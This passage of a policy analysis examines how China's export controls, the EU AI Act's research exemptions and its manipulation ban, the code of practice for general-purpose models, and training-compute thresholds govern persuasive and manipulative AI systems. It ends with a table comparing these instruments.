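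The listing gave China a say in every later negotiation. A 2024 US law required ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban, and ruled out cooperation with ByteDance on running the recommendation algorithm after a sale. In September 2025 a Chinese official said that the two governments had agreed on an arrangement that included licensing the algorithm. The deal closed in January 2026. A new joint venture took over the American business and committed to retraining the algorithm on American users' data. ByteDance kept just under 20% of the venture. Some members of Congress had questioned whether a licence was compatible with the law.

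China's export control on recommending content to individuals was effective because the algorithm involved was secret, belonged to one company and could not change hands without a visible transaction. None of this is true of an algorithm in a published paper. China's entry was also much easier to write because it covered an application instead of a general learning method.

China restricted who could have the algorithm, and the United States restricted who could own the app. Neither rule addressed the feed's effects on people, so a new owner could comply with both and still train the feed to maximise viewing time. An assessor should count a restriction on ownership or export as protection for users only if it also changes the algorithm's objective or requires someone to test its effects.

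### Research under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, regulates AI systems and general-purpose models but exempts those developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market. The Act should therefore allow the uplift tests described earlier inside a laboratory, even with a deliberately deceptive chatbot. Wernick and Meding (2026) argue in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* that the Act leaves very little room for research on prohibited systems, so a team should document its scientific purpose and keep the chatbot away from the public.

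Wernick and Meding are mainly concerned that researchers may lose their exemption by publishing. Neither exemption mentions uploading a model to a public repository, although conferences encourage it. Under the Act, even a free release can count as placing something on the market, so a team that uploads a model or offers an online demonstration might become a "provider", with the same duties as a company. For a high-risk system, which the Act defines by uses such as recruitment, education and policing, these duties include risk management and documentation for as long as the system exists. The exemption for open-source software excludes high-risk systems and gives general-purpose models only partial relief.

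The strongest objection to applying the Act to a university that posts free code is that the Act covers supply "in the course of a commercial activity", and the university is not obviously doing business. No court has settled the question. Under EU guidance, whether an activity is commercial is judged case by case, considering how regularly someone supplies products and with what intentions. Wernick and Meding favour a broader reading, because the Act protects fundamental rights and also covers public bodies. They also discuss other objections, including that the EU protects freedom of science and that product-safety law concerns finished products.

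Wernick and Meding put the chance that the EU's AI Act will influence research at more than 50%, by analogy with the EU's data protection law. That seems plausible for company laboratories and joint projects, where it is hard to separate science from product development. For a university group working alone, the more immediate risk is a cautious legal department, and Wernick and Meding think regulators are unlikely to prioritise research organisations for enforcement. They want the EU to revise the Act or issue an authoritative interpretation. In late 2025 the European Commission acknowledged that researchers need guidelines on the exemptions.

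Most papers on search carry little legal risk however the law is read, because a description of an algorithm is neither an AI system nor a model. The risk grows when the team adds a language model and an interface, for example in a public demonstration of a chatbot that plans persuasive messages. Wernick and Meding suggest publishing models instead of complete systems and stating that they are for research only, though they warn that a general-purpose model could lose its open-source status under such a restriction. Their advice is consistent with the case for releasing a search method without the parts that adapt it to people.

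### The ban on manipulation

The AI Act restricts how algorithms are used through its list of prohibited practices. Since February 2, 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, they decide something they otherwise would not have, and this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

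The fraudster's chatbot would fall under the ban, but fraud was already a crime and he is unlikely to comply. The telephone company's warning is false and changes customers' decisions, but the ban also requires significant harm, and an unwanted extra month of a contract may not be enough. The Act's recitals mention financial interests and harm that builds up over time, so a company that trapped poor customers for years would be more likely to fall under the ban. The EU's older directive on unfair commercial practices suits the ordinary case better, because it prohibits misleading consumers without requiring significant harm.

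An honest operator could also break the ban, because an effect on behaviour is enough and the recitals state that nobody needs to have intended significant harm. But a company whose search had happened to find the frightening message could argue that the technique was not "purposefully" manipulative. Its position would be much stronger if its records showed that it had tested for false claims and removed them than if they showed months of complaints and an unchanged score.

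Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the most capable or widely used ones, must assess and reduce that risk. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that they must always assess under the code, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The code covers manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers, particularly over several turns of conversation.

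The code also covers search, as it calls for evaluators to adjust the computation a model uses at run time, its tools and the software around it, so that tests reflect what a realistic misuser could get out of the model. OpenAI signed the code, so it has committed to assessing manipulation for the EU even though it dropped persuasion from its own framework. Google also signed, but Meta refused.

By December 2026 the bans and the duties for general-purpose models apply, and since August the Commission has been able to fine model providers. Chatbots must disclose that they are AI unless this is obvious. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. This makes little difference to the telephone company, because customer service is not among the listed uses.

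### What training-compute thresholds miss

Lawmakers often use the number of operations in training to decide which models need the strictest treatment. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and counts later fine-tuning toward it. Developers can estimate the number before training ends, and using it doesn't require agreement on how to measure danger. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler defend such thresholds as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, but not as a way to decide which safeguards those models need.

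A better learning algorithm makes a compute threshold a weaker filter. After a twofold gain in efficiency, a model that would have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train needs half as many, and falls below the EU threshold with the same abilities. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations when the Act came into force would take about 1.5 × 10²³ in December 2026. At a threefold rate it would take about 8 × 10²³. Both figures are far below the threshold. Even a leading company's models can fall below California's higher limit of 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer operations than that to train.

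A fixed limit works better when the aim is to review only the newest capabilities, because the leading models usually stay above it for longer than their imitators. But fraud only requires a model that is convincing enough, and imitators that fall below the limit may still be.

The EU threshold counts the operations used to train a model but leaves out search during use. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that took 7 × 10²³ operations, a fourteenth of the threshold. Yet in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a Llama model of this size was as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o once a reward model chose among its drafts during use.

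The Act counts computation used to generate training data, so a developer who searches for good replies and trains a model on them should include the computation used in that search. But this seldom affects operators who adapt another developer's model. Commission guidelines generally treat them as providers of a new model only if they use more than a third of the original training computation. Reinforcement learning on the scale of TinyZero's $30 experiment is thousands of times below that threshold.

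Several alternatives would catch more of these cases:

- Capability and reach. The Commission can already designate a model below 10²⁵ operations on the basis of test results, its number of users and other criteria. It can also change the threshold as algorithms improve. Tests would have to include search, or they would repeat the omission.
- A moving or combined measure. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, criticises fixed limits and recommends thresholds that adjust over time, together with an index of several risk factors.
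- The company instead of the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large developers according to features such as their spending on research. California partly does this by placing heavier duties on developers with revenue above $500 million.

Regulating large developers would reveal more about secret algorithms, because regulators could ask about methods as well as finished models, but it would miss a small fraud ring. Tests of capability and reach are more useful for interactive systems, especially if an operator must repeat them after increasing the search budget. For example, a telephone company that moves from 10 simulations to 50 may send its customers different messages the next day without having trained anything.

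### The instruments compared

| Instrument | What triggers it | What it reaches | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | An application to a participating grant programme | Planned algorithms, models and uses | Work with other funding, including company research |
| Germany's committees | A researcher asks for advice on significant, direct misuse risks | Planned algorithms, models and uses | Risks that researchers do not recognise; advice is not binding |
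| Conference rules | Submission of a paper | The algorithm, as described by its authors | Comes late; short or stock answers are often enough |
| US life-science policy of 2024 | Listed agents and outcomes, or a possible pandemic pathogen | Experiments in biology | No equivalent list for learning algorithms |
| US export regulations | Transfer of unpublished technology to a foreign recipient | Unpublished algorithms, code and models | Published work and most fundamental research |
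| US rule on model weights (2025, withdrawn) | Export of unpublished weights above 10²⁶ training operations | Models | Never enforced; left out algorithms and search during use |
| China's restricted-export list | Transfer of personalised recommendation technology abroad | An algorithm for one application | Does not test effects on users; cannot recall published methods |
| AI Act: ban on manipulation | Distorted decisions that cause or are likely to cause significant harm | Systems and their use | Smaller harms, and operators who ignore the law |
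| AI Act: systemic-risk duties and the code of practice | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or designation by the Commission | Models, with search included in tests under the code | Small models with strong search; planners that outsiders add later |
| California's frontier AI law | More than 10²⁶ training operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Models and their developers | Efficient models below the limit, and most everyday manipulation |
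| EU law on unfair commercial practices | A business misleads or pressures consumers | Use, with or without AI | Acts on a practice, not on the algorithm behind it; fraudsters who hide |
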